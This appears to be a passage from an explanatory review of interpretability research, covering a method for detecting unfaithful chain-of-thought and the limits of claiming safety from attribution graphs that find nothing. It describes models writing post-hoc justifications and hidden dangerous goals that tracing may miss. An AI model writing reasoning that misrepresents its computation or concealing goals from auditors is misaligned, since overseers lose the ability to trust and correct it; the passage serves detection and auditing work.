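*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs for the harder task of testing whether a written chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. A correct chain can fail this test, for example if the model computed the answer first and then wrote a justification.

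The CIE-Scorer method picks a few tokens in each sentence where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. It traces a small graph from these tokens and uses a neural network to turn the graph into a vector. It takes a second vector from the model's ordinary activations on the same sentence. CIE-Scorer then compares the two sequences of vectors, including how the sentences relate to one another, and treats a large distance as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

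It classified 69–78% of the chains correctly on four sets of questions. It did better than the other methods on each set, though two tables in the paper swap the results for mathematics and biology. It again transferred poorly to and from the mathematics questions. Selecting tokens also reduced peak memory by about half compared with Zhao and colleagues' method, which ran out of memory on two of the sets.

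Shen and colleagues train the networks to make the distance small for chains that people labelled faithful and large for those they labelled unfaithful. The labellers judged visible signs, such as a justification that seems to come after the decision, and couldn't see the model's internal steps. A high score therefore shows that the method agrees with their judgements, but the training doesn't guarantee that the distance directly measures the mismatch between the model's words and its computation. Reproducing the judgements requires only informative graphs, but proving that a chain misrepresents the model's computation requires faithful ones. An intervention on the disputed step would be better evidence of misrepresentation than the score.

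### What a clean graph can exclude

In a system card, which describes a new model's abilities, tests and risks, a developer might report a harmful mechanism found using attribution graphs. If interventions confirm the mechanism, this is useful evidence even though the graphs are incomplete. A developer might instead report finding nothing of concern in the graphs, which is a claim of absence.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that there is a very significant chance their method would miss the computation that matters for safety, so a failure to find problems should change our view of a model only modestly.

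To see how modest the change could be, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and that tracing would reveal it a quarter of the time. (The quarter is an assumption here, since the share of prompts that gave insight isn't a detection rate.) If tracing finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the chance of a hidden mechanism becomes

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.75}{0.10 \times 0.75 + 0.90} \approx 0.077.$$

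The risk falls from 10% to about 8%. With a method that found 90% of such mechanisms, it would fall to about 1%. A developer who wanted to claim a larger reduction would first have to measure the detection rate. One way is to have auditors search test models for goals that other researchers planted, without telling the auditors what to look for.

A graph explains particular output tokens on one prompt, so it may miss a hidden goal that affects a long answer without determining any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a more general direction in the model's activations, such as one that represents refusing or making a certain suggestion, but they note that few researchers have tried this. An auditor would first have to find a suitable direction, which requires some idea of what the model might be hiding.
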